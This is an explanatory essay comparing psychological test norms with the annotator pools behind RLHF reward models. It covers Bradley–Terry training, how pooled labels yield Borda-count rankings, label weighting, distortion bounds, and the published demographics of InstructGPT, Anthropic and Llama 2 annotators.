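# Who Is the Norming Population Behind a Reward Model, and Why It Matters

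## Test norms, reward models and how far the comparison holds

Psychological and educational tests come with norms, which are statistics describing how a chosen group scored. A parent learns very little from a child's forty correct answers on a reasoning test without norms showing how other children of the same age did. A reward model is a newer scoring instrument, a neural network that takes a request and a language model's response and gives the response a score. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers train them toward responses with high scores. The scores are based on the choices of annotators, who compare responses and mark the better one.

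Test scores and reward model scores both depend on a selected group of people. A test's norming population is the population whose scores its scale represents, and its norm sample is the group of people who took the test so that the publisher could set the norms. The counterpart for a reward model is the annotator pool, which is all the annotators whose judgements went into a given dataset. Test publishers have had more than a century to learn what goes wrong when they choose a norm sample badly or keep it too long, while developers of reward models have had about a decade. Many of the publishers' lessons apply to reward models, but the comparison fails on a central point, which makes the choice of annotators matter more than the choice of a norm sample.

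### From a raw score to a standard score

A raw score is usually a count of correct answers, and publishers convert it to a scale score to make it easier to interpret. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a handbook chapter on educational measurement, gives the common linear conversion. The publisher picks the mean and standard deviation that reported scores should have in the reference group, then shifts and stretches the raw scores to fit. IQ scales use a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the conversion takes two steps:

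z = (x − mean) / SD

IQ = 100 + 15z

Here x is the examinee's raw score, and the mean and standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread) come from the norm sample.

Suppose a child has a raw score of 40. Against a norm sample with a mean of 50 and an SD of 10, z is −1 and the IQ is 85. Against a sample with a mean of 45 and the same SD, z is −0.5 and the IQ is 92.5. If scores are normally distributed, the child scored higher than about 16% of the first sample and about 31% of the second. A school that offers extra help to children with IQs below 90 would help this child only under the first set of norms.

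Changing the norm sample does not change the order of the examinees. A classmate with a raw score of 44 gets an IQ of 91 on the first norms and 98.5 on the second, six points ahead of the first child both times. A norm sample with a different SD would widen or narrow that gap but could not reverse it, because the formula is a straight line with an upward slope.

Standard scores also let an examiner compare results from different scales. *Developing Norm-Referenced Standardized Tests* (1989) uses the example of Kendra, a baby who takes the Bayley Scales of Infant Development. Converting Kendra's raw scores to standard scores lets the examiner see where Kendra stands among the babies in the normative sample and compare the mental and motor scores.

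Test publishers can choose from several kinds of norm group. Moses lists national norms, which describe a nationally representative sample at the relevant age or school level, and local norms for a particular district or institution. Moses also lists user norms, which cover whoever took the test in a given period, and convenience norms, which cover whoever was available when the developers built it. The professional standards for testing ask that norms refer to clearly described populations. *Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of lecture slides, quotes this rule alongside a shorter checklist of recency, representativeness and relevance.

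### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores

An IQ is a norm-referenced score, meaning it compares a person with a reference group. A criterion-referenced score shows whether a person meets a stated requirement, regardless of how others score. Driving tests are scored this way, so every candidate on a given day could pass, or none. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) applies both terms to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test, so one raw score can be interpreted both ways. For example, 40 correct answers may place a pupil at the 16th percentile and also be enough to pass.

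A pass mark also depends on a group of people. Moses describes the usual procedure, in which a panel of judges starts from a statement of what a competent examinee knows and can do, then looks for the score that matches it. The panel often sees data on how examinees actually performed, which brings back some norm-referenced information. Criterion-referencing therefore removes the norm sample but still relies on the judgement of a selected group, and that group resembles annotators much more than a norm sample does.

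### How a reward model gets its scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, made reward models widespread. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators. The prompts were mostly requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's test interface, and annotators wrote the rest. Annotators also wrote sample answers, called demonstrations, which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate. To produce data for the reward model, annotators ranked between four and nine of the language model's responses to each of some 33,000 prompts.

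A ranking of four responses breaks down into six pairs, and a ranking of nine into 36, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Developers have tried other formats, including thumbs up or down and graded scales (an early version of Anthropic's Claude used eight points). Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, that almost everyone still reduces the data to chosen-and-rejected pairs before training.

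To get from pairs to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets it out for reward models. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

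Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))], which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Mathematicians write this function of the difference as σ. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher.

Training begins with a network whose rewards fit the annotators' choices poorly and adjusts it to reduce a penalty, the loss. For each pair the loss is

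loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 if the network scores the chosen response two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. A larger loss leads to a larger adjustment. OpenAI averaged this loss over all the pairs from a prompt.

When many annotators judge the same pair, the fitted reward difference summarises how they divided. If 75 in 100 choose A, the loss is lowest when the formula's probability equals 0.75, which means a reward difference of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 in favour of A. If only 40 in 100 choose A, the best-fitting difference is about 0.4 in favour of B. Standard practice pools all the annotators in one such calculation, and *PEBS* (2026) points out that the result describes an average rater who may not match any actual one.

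In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Optimising hard against an imperfect score tends to produce odd text, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with a coefficient β that sets the penalty's strength. If training reached the exact optimum of this combined objective, the odds of the language model writing A instead of B would equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

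When β is below 1, a modest majority among annotators becomes a much larger one in the language model's output, leaving the minority underrepresented. If annotators split 60 to 40 in favor of A over B, the reward difference is log(1.5). With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so a model that initially wrote A and B equally often would end up writing A more than 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum and β varies between projects, so the size of the shift will differ, but its direction is the same whenever β is below 1.

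The same expression shows that both the size and the sign of a reward difference matter. Yang writes that any two reward models with the same preference rankings would lead to the same trained language model. That is right when a developer keeps only the top-scoring response out of several, but it is too strong for training with a drift penalty, where a two-point lead shifts the model further toward the higher-scoring response than a one-point lead does.

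### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison holds only in a fairly narrow sense. Developers of both tests and reward models select some people, collect data from them, and use the data to give a score its meaning, which doesn't automatically carry over to a different population. Ouyang and colleagues stated directly that their procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. Test norms and reward models differ in almost every other detail.

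| | Norm-referenced test | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What receives the score | A person's answers | A language model's response |
| What the selected group does | Takes the same test | Judges the responses |
| What decides which answers earn credit | The developer's scoring key | The annotators' choices, under the developer's instructions |
| Midpoint of the scale | The norm sample's mean | None; the developer picks a zero |
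| Unit of the scale | The norm sample's SD | The log odds of an annotator's choice |
| Effect of a different group | Scores shift or stretch, and their order stays | The order itself can change |

The comparison fails mainly in the second and third rows. Members of a norm sample take the same test as the examinee, and someone else has already decided which answers are correct. Annotators don't take the test but decide what counts as a good answer, so they supply the scoring key as well as the scale. A poor norm sample gives the child with 40 correct answers the wrong IQ, but the classmate still scores higher. Because annotators also supply the key, a poorly chosen pool can change the ranking itself and give the wrong response the highest score.

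In some tests, a sample does shape the scoring key. A test score is a weighted sum of item scores. The weights usually all equal one, but some developers estimate them from data, and Moses notes that the weights then reflect the characteristics of the sample. One famous personality test went further and drew its scoring key from the same comparison group that supplied its norms. The professional standards have a separate rule for estimated weights. According to Standard 3.13 in the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003), the sample used to estimate them should be large enough and representative of the population for which the developer intends the test. For anyone choosing annotators, that rule is a closer precedent than the rules about norms.

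An older line of work, on scales built from human judgments, is an even closer parallel to reward models. In 1910 the psychologist Edward Thorndike built a scale of handwriting quality by having competent judges rank samples from children in the fifth to eighth grades and averaging the rankings. In the 1920s L. L. Thurstone developed the law of comparative judgment, which derives a scale from any set of pairwise comparisons by assuming that the differences follow a normal curve. The Bradley–Terry model does the same with a slightly different curve. A reward model is roughly Thorndike's scale with a neural network added, so that it can score samples no judge has seen. Thorndike wanted competent judges and was not concerned with whether they resembled any wider population. Whether annotators should resemble one is a separate dispute.

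The comparison also fails for the zero of the scale. An IQ of 100 is the average of the norm sample, but a reward of zero corresponds to no such average, because the Bradley–Terry formula contains only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the differences, the predicted preferences and the loss unchanged. The final language model would not change either, since the training expression above also depends only on differences. The annotators' choices therefore cannot fix a zero, and developers who want one must choose it. OpenAI shifted its reward model so that the annotators' demonstrations had an average score of zero. Those demonstrations are the closest thing in the pipeline to a norm sample in the strict sense, because they are a set of answers to the same kind of prompt, scored on the same key. But they only determine where zero falls,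 so using other demonstrations at this step would not change how the reward model ranks responses.

Because rewards have no fixed zero, they also can't be compared across prompts the way Kendra's examiner compared standard scores across tests. An examiner can set a mental score beside a motor score because both are based on the same babies. Annotators compared responses only within a prompt, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show that the first response is better of its kind.

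The makeup of the annotator pool matters more when the developer's instructions leave more open. OpenAI's annotators worked from detailed written guidance that required them to infer what the user wanted and consider truthfulness and possible harm. To that extent, they resembled examiners marking to a rubric, yet they agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement is surely due to carelessness or near-ties, and some may reflect real differences of opinion, but we can't tell from the figure alone how much is due to each. Lambert lists whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values as an open question. Lambert also describes preference pairs that need no annotator, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, or a response that obeys an instruction to write in lowercase and one that ignores it, where a short program checks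 the result. Those labels are fully criterion-referenced and don't depend on anyone's demographics.

Annotators' choices may also not measure stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) borrows from survey research the idea of a non-attitude, an answer that a person gives without a stable opinion behind it. Non-attitudes do not predict behaviour, and they change when the researcher asks again. The paper accepts that annotators probably do have stable preferences where one response is plainly better, and places the problem in open-ended or value-laden comparisons. Examinees in a norm sample guess too, but their guesses are marked against an answer key, while annotators' guesses become part of the standard that the reward model learns. In those comparisons, a 60–40 split might not recur even with the same 100 people, and if it did not, a careful description of who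 they were would explain little about the score.

Researchers have already discussed norming for language models, but in the context of tests that the models themselves take. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, review attempts to give language models personality inventories, value surveys and ability tests, and they count norming among the properties that remain "significantly underdeveloped". Nobody has settled whether a model's score should be compared with those of other models, humans, or the same model under different prompts. Choosing a comparison population would give the model's test results a context, but it would not identify the people whose judgements trained the reward model.

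## How the mix of annotators sets the order of rewards

When annotators disagree about two responses, a standard reward model still gives one response a higher reward. It does so by an old rule from voting theory, which few developers choose deliberately. Under this rule, the response with the highest reward can change when the mix of annotators shifts by a few percentage points, or when some annotators do more of the labeling than others.

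### Two groups and three responses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job and start a business. Response A gives a firm recommendation, B lists the pros and cons, and C suggests seeing a careers adviser. Group 1 likes direct answers and ranks A over B over C. Group 2 dislikes being told what to do and ranks B over C over A. Group 1 supplies a share p of the labels, annotators always choose according to their group's ranking, and each pair comes up equally often.

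A then beats B in a share p of their comparisons and beats C in the same share. B beats C every time, because both groups prefer it. Adding up each response's win rates gives

A: p + p = 2p

B: (1 − p) + 1 = 2 − p

C: (1 − p) + 0 = 1 − p

If p is 0.6, the totals are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. B comes first, even though 60% of the labels come from people whose favourite is A. A leads only when 2p is greater than 2 − p, or when p is above two thirds.

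These totals are Borda counts. Under Borda's rule with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. With 60 voters from group 1 and 40 from group 2, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, which are the same totals multiplied by 100. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates a counterintuitive result with the same 3-to-2 split, among five people choosing between colours.

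In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard reward-model training ranks responses by Borda count whenever there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. The obvious example is the annotator's identity, but the day of the week and the criterion an annotator had in mind also count.

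### Why the loss leads to Borda count

The proof starts from the lowest point of the Bradley–Terry loss, where a tiny change to any one reward no longer reduces the loss. For each response, that condition means that the wins the formula predicts add up to the wins the annotators actually gave:

sum of σ(r(A) − r(X)) = sum of P(A preferred to X), over every other response X

Suppose B has a higher fitted reward than A. The formula then predicts that B wins more often than A against any third response and wins most of its direct comparisons with A. B's predicted total wins are therefore higher, and since predicted and actual totals match, so is B's actual total. Equal rewards likewise imply equal totals, so the rewards and the Borda counts always put the responses in the same order.

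The condition constrains only the totals, so the fit can be badly wrong about a particular pair. In the example, with p = 0.6 and C's reward set to zero, the condition gives rewards of about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B.

| Pair | Annotators' choices | Prediction from the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three rewards can reproduce the middle column. B always beats C, which requires a large gap between their rewards, but A beats B and C equally often, which requires those rewards to be equal. If the data contained only A and B, the fit would be exact and A's reward would be about 0.4 higher than B's. Adding comparisons with C, which nobody ranks first, puts B's reward 0.3 above A's. With a drift penalty of 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the language model writing B instead of A by about 21.

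The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any value for any response. The last assumption is the least realistic. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that rewards that are linear functions of fixed features cannot implement Borda count, and can contradict pairwise majorities even when every pair has the same number of comparisons. Large neural networks are much more flexible, but they do not learn each prompt separately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a further caution from Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endless responses and changes while developers collect the data. Borda count is probably best treated as a good approximation. The learned rewards followed it closely in a small simulation by Siththaranjan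 and colleagues with one hidden yes-or-no variable.

Borda count also gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. If everyone in group 1 claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0. A would then come first, with its total unchanged at 1.2. Annotators would have to coordinate and guess which responses were close rivals, so misreporting is more of a concern with an organised campaign than with ordinary contract work.

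### Majority votes and pooled labels

Instead of pooling every label, a developer with several labels per pair could take a majority vote on each pair and train on the winners. At 60/40, A then beats both B and C, so it comes first. The share of annotators who must favor A for it to come first drops from two thirds to one half.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on these majority labels ranks responses by the Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents each response beats. A Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other one by majority, always comes first under this rule. However, the labels don't record the size of the majority. In the example, a 51/49 split gives the same majority labels as group 1 would produce alone, so the reward model learns nothing from group 2.

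Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary practice often achieves the same result by accident. Each pair usually gets only one label because a second is expensive, so every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. They prove that if one response wins all its recorded comparisons, standard training puts it first. But a response that wins among the recorded labels may not win in the population. In the example with a 60/40 split, if a different random annotator labels each pair, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), and the three fitted rewards are equal.

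If one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT, A has a 60% chance of coming first on any single prompt. But the network learns from thousands of prompts, and to the extent that it treats similar prompts alike, their labels combine into the same 60/40 mixture. B is then likely to rank first again. The one-label theorem describes how a reward model treats its dataset, so it offers little reassurance about how the model represents the people who labeled the data.

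### Labels count, not people

The p in these formulas is a share of labels, which equals the share of annotators only when each annotator supplies the same number of labels. Test publishers rarely have to make this distinction because each member of a norm sample takes the test once, but an annotator can supply one label or thousands.

Suppose a pool of 100 annotators has 80 in group 1 and 20 in group 2. If each annotator gives one label, p is 0.8 and the totals are 1.6 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.2 for C, so A ranks first. If each member of group 2 instead gives four labels while each member of group 1 still gives one, each group supplies 80 labels, p falls to 0.5, and the totals become 1.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C. B now ranks first, although the annotators and their opinions are the same.

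In general, if group 1 has n₁ people giving w₁ labels each and group 2 has n₂ people giving w₂ each, then

p = n₁w₁ / (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂)

With 80 people in group 1 and 20 in group 2, B ranks first once members of group 2 give, on average, more than twice as many labels as members of group 1. A majority vote over the raw labels doesn't fix this. If each member of group 2 gives four labels for every one from a member of group 1, the vote between A and B is tied, and at five B wins. A developer could truthfully report that 80% of the annotators belonged to group 1 and still release a reward model that ranks group 2's favourite first. Weighting the labels can correct the imbalance, but only if the dataset records who gave each one.

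Siththaranjan and colleagues connect their theorem to voting by people, but they assume that each person is equally likely to supply the next comparison. That assumption fails when some annotators supply more comparisons than others. The rest of the result still holds, but each annotator's vote is weighted by how many comparisons they supply.

### Which pairs the annotators see

The example also assumed that every pair comes up equally often. Developers usually sample responses from a language model, which writes some kinds of answer much more often than others. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the Borda result to this case in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. The order of rewards then follows how likely each response is to be preferred to one drawn at random from the dataset's distribution, so comparisons with common responses count for more. Their proof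 is for direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but they note that the same reasoning applies to RLHF.

Let c be the share of sampled responses that are C, and count a response drawn against itself as half a win. With the annotators fixed at 60/40, B's score minus A's is

0.4c − 0.1(1 − c)

B leads when the language model writes C more than a fifth of the time (c above 0.2), and A leads when it writes C less often than that. Under equal sampling c is one third, so B leads. Adding near-copies of C to the dataset has the same effect as raising c, because each copy gives B another easy win. So a developer can reverse the ranking by switching to a new language model for generating responses, even with the same annotators, and more data of the same kind would not correct the reversal.

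Shirali and colleagues checked how often this could matter using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly different political groups favoured each answer option, then calculated the Borda order under different rates of sampling the options. The order could change in 306 questions (20%), and the top option in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling between options was enough to change the order. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Equal sampling put the third of the four options first, although every political group ranked it second or third. These calculations use survey answers, not trained reward models, but they suggest that the reversal can happen without carefully invented preferences.

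### What comparisons leave out

Whether B is the wrong winner at 60/40 depends on how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose people in group 1 value A at 10, B at 3 and C at 2, and people in group 2 value B at 3, C at 2 and A at 0. The averages are 6 for A and 3 for B, so a reward model that puts B first goes against both the majority and the average. If group 1 values A at only 4, A's average falls to 2.4 and B is the better choice. The labels are identical in both cases, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much.

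Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

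If a developer can question one person repeatedly, that person's mistakes help show how strongly they prefer one response to another, since people make more mistakes when they value two responses almost equally. This does not work for a crowd of anonymous people, because a 60/40 split could come from 100 people who each slightly prefer A or from two firmly opposed camps. Shirali and colleagues prove that the impossibility holds for any model in which the chance of choosing a response changes smoothly with its value.

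They take the average across types of user as the proper target, partly because most other ways of combining rewards give results that depend on arbitrary features of the scale. They also say that the choice is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people extra weight. Borda count, by contrast, tends to favour compromise. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest mildly prefer a medium length. The average ranks long and short joint first, while Borda count ranks medium first. Some developers might reasonably prefer the medium summary, but for reasons that the average doesn't capture.

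Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value this missing information can cost. Their measure, distortion, is the best average value that any policy could achieve divided by the average value that the trained model actually achieves, on the worst possible population. Values run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry formula, with value differences multiplied by a constant k. A higher k means more reliable choices. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

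(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible responses. At k = 5, where a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time, the bound is about 2.5.

The proof uses a small minority of annotators who value one response at 1 and every other response at 0. The majority gives that response 0 and every other response a tiny positive value. With the right group sizes, the labels for every pair split exactly 50/50, so no algorithm can identify the minority's favourite from the labels, even though it has by far the highest average value.

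Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this bound. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, its worst case at k = 5 is between 2.5 and 6.4. With such a limit, the worst case can grow exponentially in k. Nash learning from human feedback meets the bound. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than using a single reward. In the 60/40 example, with no limit on drift, it would always write A.

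The exponential result depends on annotators mostly comparing responses that the starting model rarely writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, focuses on that mismatch. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The reply finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one when the comparison data match the starting model's own outputs. When the two differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. "Best possible" presumably means the best that such data allow, since the earlier lower bound covers every method. Together, the two papers give a good reason to have annotators compare what the current model actually writes, and a weaker reason to abandon reward models.

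### Rewards that keep the disagreement

Some of the lost information can be recovered if the dataset records which labels came from the same person. If 100 people are each 60% likely to choose A, two independent answers from one person will agree about 52% of the time. If instead 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B, two answers from one person will always agree. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same annotator to estimate how much people differ, then correct the training loss for it. The correction is approximate but needs no demographic data.

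They also tried a richer dataset, with labels from every type of user. They invented three types of user, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length, then relabelled a public set of chatbot conversations accordingly and trained reward models on it. Models trained in the ordinary way on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. This is a modest gain, and real annotators don't fall into three known types.

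Another approach changes what the reward model outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which each response gets a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In the simpler version, the network gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B becomes

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is close to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, with a separate spread for each response. It can fit the 60/40 example almost perfectly by giving A a slightly higher mean than B and a very wide spread, while B and C get narrow ones. A developer who ranks by the mean would then choose A. One who ranks by a low percentile, to avoid responses that some people strongly dislike, would choose B and put A last.

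They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The combined data do not include a label for which criterion applied. The text itself explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the model detected the hidden difference.

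They then tested jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model ranked by its mean did worse, at 32.1%, but ranking by the lowest percentile cut the rate to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2%. The improvement came from this cautious ranking rule, which relies on the extra information in the distributional model. The rule suits jailbreaks, but in a dispute over taste it would give any sizeable minority something close to a veto. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no standard type of estimator can reliably recover the variance between people from anonymous labels alone, so the spread estimated by such a model depends partly on the shape of distribution its designers assume.

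A simpler change keeps the single reward but alters the gaps. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtract a margin m from the reward difference in the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin is 1 when all judges agree about a pair and 0 when they split evenly. A 6–4 split among ten judges gives 0.2. Training therefore pushes the two rewards further apart in uncontested pairs than in contested ones. Ten human labels per pair would have cost too much, so the ten judgements came from a language model, Llama 3 70B.

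They tested the resulting reward model on 150 examples for which three people had estimated how ten others would split. On the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and those estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 44 with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The test is small, and both the training margins and the estimates are guesses about how a population would split, so it provides little evidence about any actual population. In the A/B/C example, with pooled labels and margins calculated from the true 60/40 splits, B stays first and its lead over A grows from about 0.3 to about 0.5.

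Developers can also use different rankings for different groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that varies its responses by user group, including when groups overlap. Each group gets the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population, measured against the best fixed mix of responses for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the drift limit allows the model to write it, that group loses almost nothing. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. In the A/B/C example, group 1 would get A and group 2 would get B, whatever the value of p. The developer needs to know each user's groups during both training and use, and small groups need proportionally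 more data overall.

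## Who supplies the judgements behind reward models

In the A/B/C examples, we knew the makeup of the annotator pool, but outsiders don't know it for most commercial reward models. In 2022, when a few dozen people did most of the work, OpenAI and Anthropic described their annotators in some detail. Developers have disclosed much less about the annotators for later models, and language models now supply many of the labels.

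### Three early pools

OpenAI hired about 40 annotators for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data vendor. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of those, 14 were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents and Americans 17%, with the rest spread over seven other countries. Annotators in an earlier OpenAI pool, who judged summaries of text, were more likely to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

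Ouyang and colleagues write that the InstructGPT annotators mostly came from the United States or Southeast Asia, but their survey supports this only weakly. Filipinos and Americans together made up 39% of respondents. The claim probably rests on the 53% who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The published results list no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi respondents may well have chosen Southeast Asian. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what developers have published about six families of language models, repeats the 53% as the share based in Southeast Asia, but the published survey results don't show where respondents lived.

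These figures also leave out about half the pool, because about 21 annotators did not reply. Ten respondents identified as Southeast Asian, so the true Southeast Asian share of the pool could be anywhere from 25% to 78%. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many labels each annotator supplied, which matters because p is a share of labels. The prompts came from another narrow group. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist, and the first people on it were OpenAI employees.

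Anthropic recruited differently for the dataset described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It invited US workers with the "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the early data, so ten people with similar tastes could have supplied 40% of it. Anthropic later added workers from Upwork, but MTurk workers still accounted for about 80% of its datasets.

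Anthropic also tried MTurk workers from other countries. Its spot checks suggested that their data were considerably worse, but it did not study this systematically. The nationality of the pool therefore depended largely on an informal judgement about data quality.

Meta collected far more data for *Llama 2* (2023), about 1.4 million comparisons, but did not publish how many annotators it used or their countries, ages or education levels. It reported that the choice of vendor or platform could markedly change a model's performance. That observation came from demonstrations rather than comparisons, but it is still a good reason to want to know who the annotators were.

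Some of the judgements behind Llama 2 also came from Anthropic's annotators. Meta trained its safety reward model on its own comparisons and all of Anthropic's roughly 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Meta did not publish a description of its contractors, and even that would have left out the workers who judged Anthropic's comparisons.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic, 2022 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
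| Number of annotators | About 40 | Survey covers 115 "general" and 28 "select" workers | Not reported |
| Country | Ten nationalities among survey respondents | Mainly or entirely US | Not reported |
| Age | 74% under 35 | Under 45: 59% of general, 89% of select | Not reported |
| University degree | 89% | 64% of general, 71% of select | Not reported |
| Recruitment | Upwork and Scale AI | MTurk and Upwork | Outside vendors, for at least some of the work |
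| Screening | Agreement with researchers, plus other tests | Spot checks of writing | Tests of language and guidelines, possibly only for people who wrote demonstrations |
| Share of the work | Not reported | About 20 people supplied 80% of early data | Not reported |

### How screening narrows a pool

Developers rarely use everyone they recruit. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of RLHF methods, says annotators are typically tested on how well they agree with one another and with experts. For InstructGPT, the experts were OpenAI researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with the researchers on each task. The researchers also graded responses that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts, with a target score of 6 out of 7.

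OpenAI wanted annotators who could recognise offensive text aimed at many different groups. It could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. This may have widened the pool's range of knowledge, while the agreement tests pulled the pool toward the researchers' views. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that checking annotators against the designers' labels treats them as stand-ins for the designers.

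The A/B/C example shows how strong that pull could be. Suppose the researchers all share group 1's ranking (A, B, C). An applicant from group 2, who ranks B first and A last, agrees with them on only one of the three pairs. If the two groups agree on all the other prompts in the test, group 2's agreement with the researchers falls below 75% when more than three eighths of the prompts are like this one. A strict cutoff would then exclude everyone in group 2, and A would come first no matter how many of them had applied.

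OpenAI's cutoff was not strict, and the available evidence doesn't show that screening made its pool more uniform. To check its results, OpenAI hired some annotators from the same vendors without screening them. These unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened annotators. The comparison is rough, since the two groups may not have judged the same responses. It also doesn't show whether the screened annotators' judgements were closer to the researchers' own, because people can share the researchers' general outlook and still disagree on close calls.

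Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and "the wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. However, Anthropic did read the conversations of its most prolific workers and keep those whose writing was sophisticated and varied, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges of responses.

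The people who passed this test were younger, although the test had nothing to do with age. In Anthropic's survey, 39% of general workers were 45 or older, compared with 11% of select workers, none of whom was over 54. White workers made up 82% of the general sample and 68% of the select group. The select group had only 28 people, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Two select workers were under 25, an age group missing from the general sample, so the select group was not simply a subset of that sample, and differences in recruitment may explain part of the gap.

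Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) set a stricter entry test for annotators in *HPSv3*, a more recent reward model that scores AI-generated pictures. Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs of images. Candidate annotators then had to match the artists' choice on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set.

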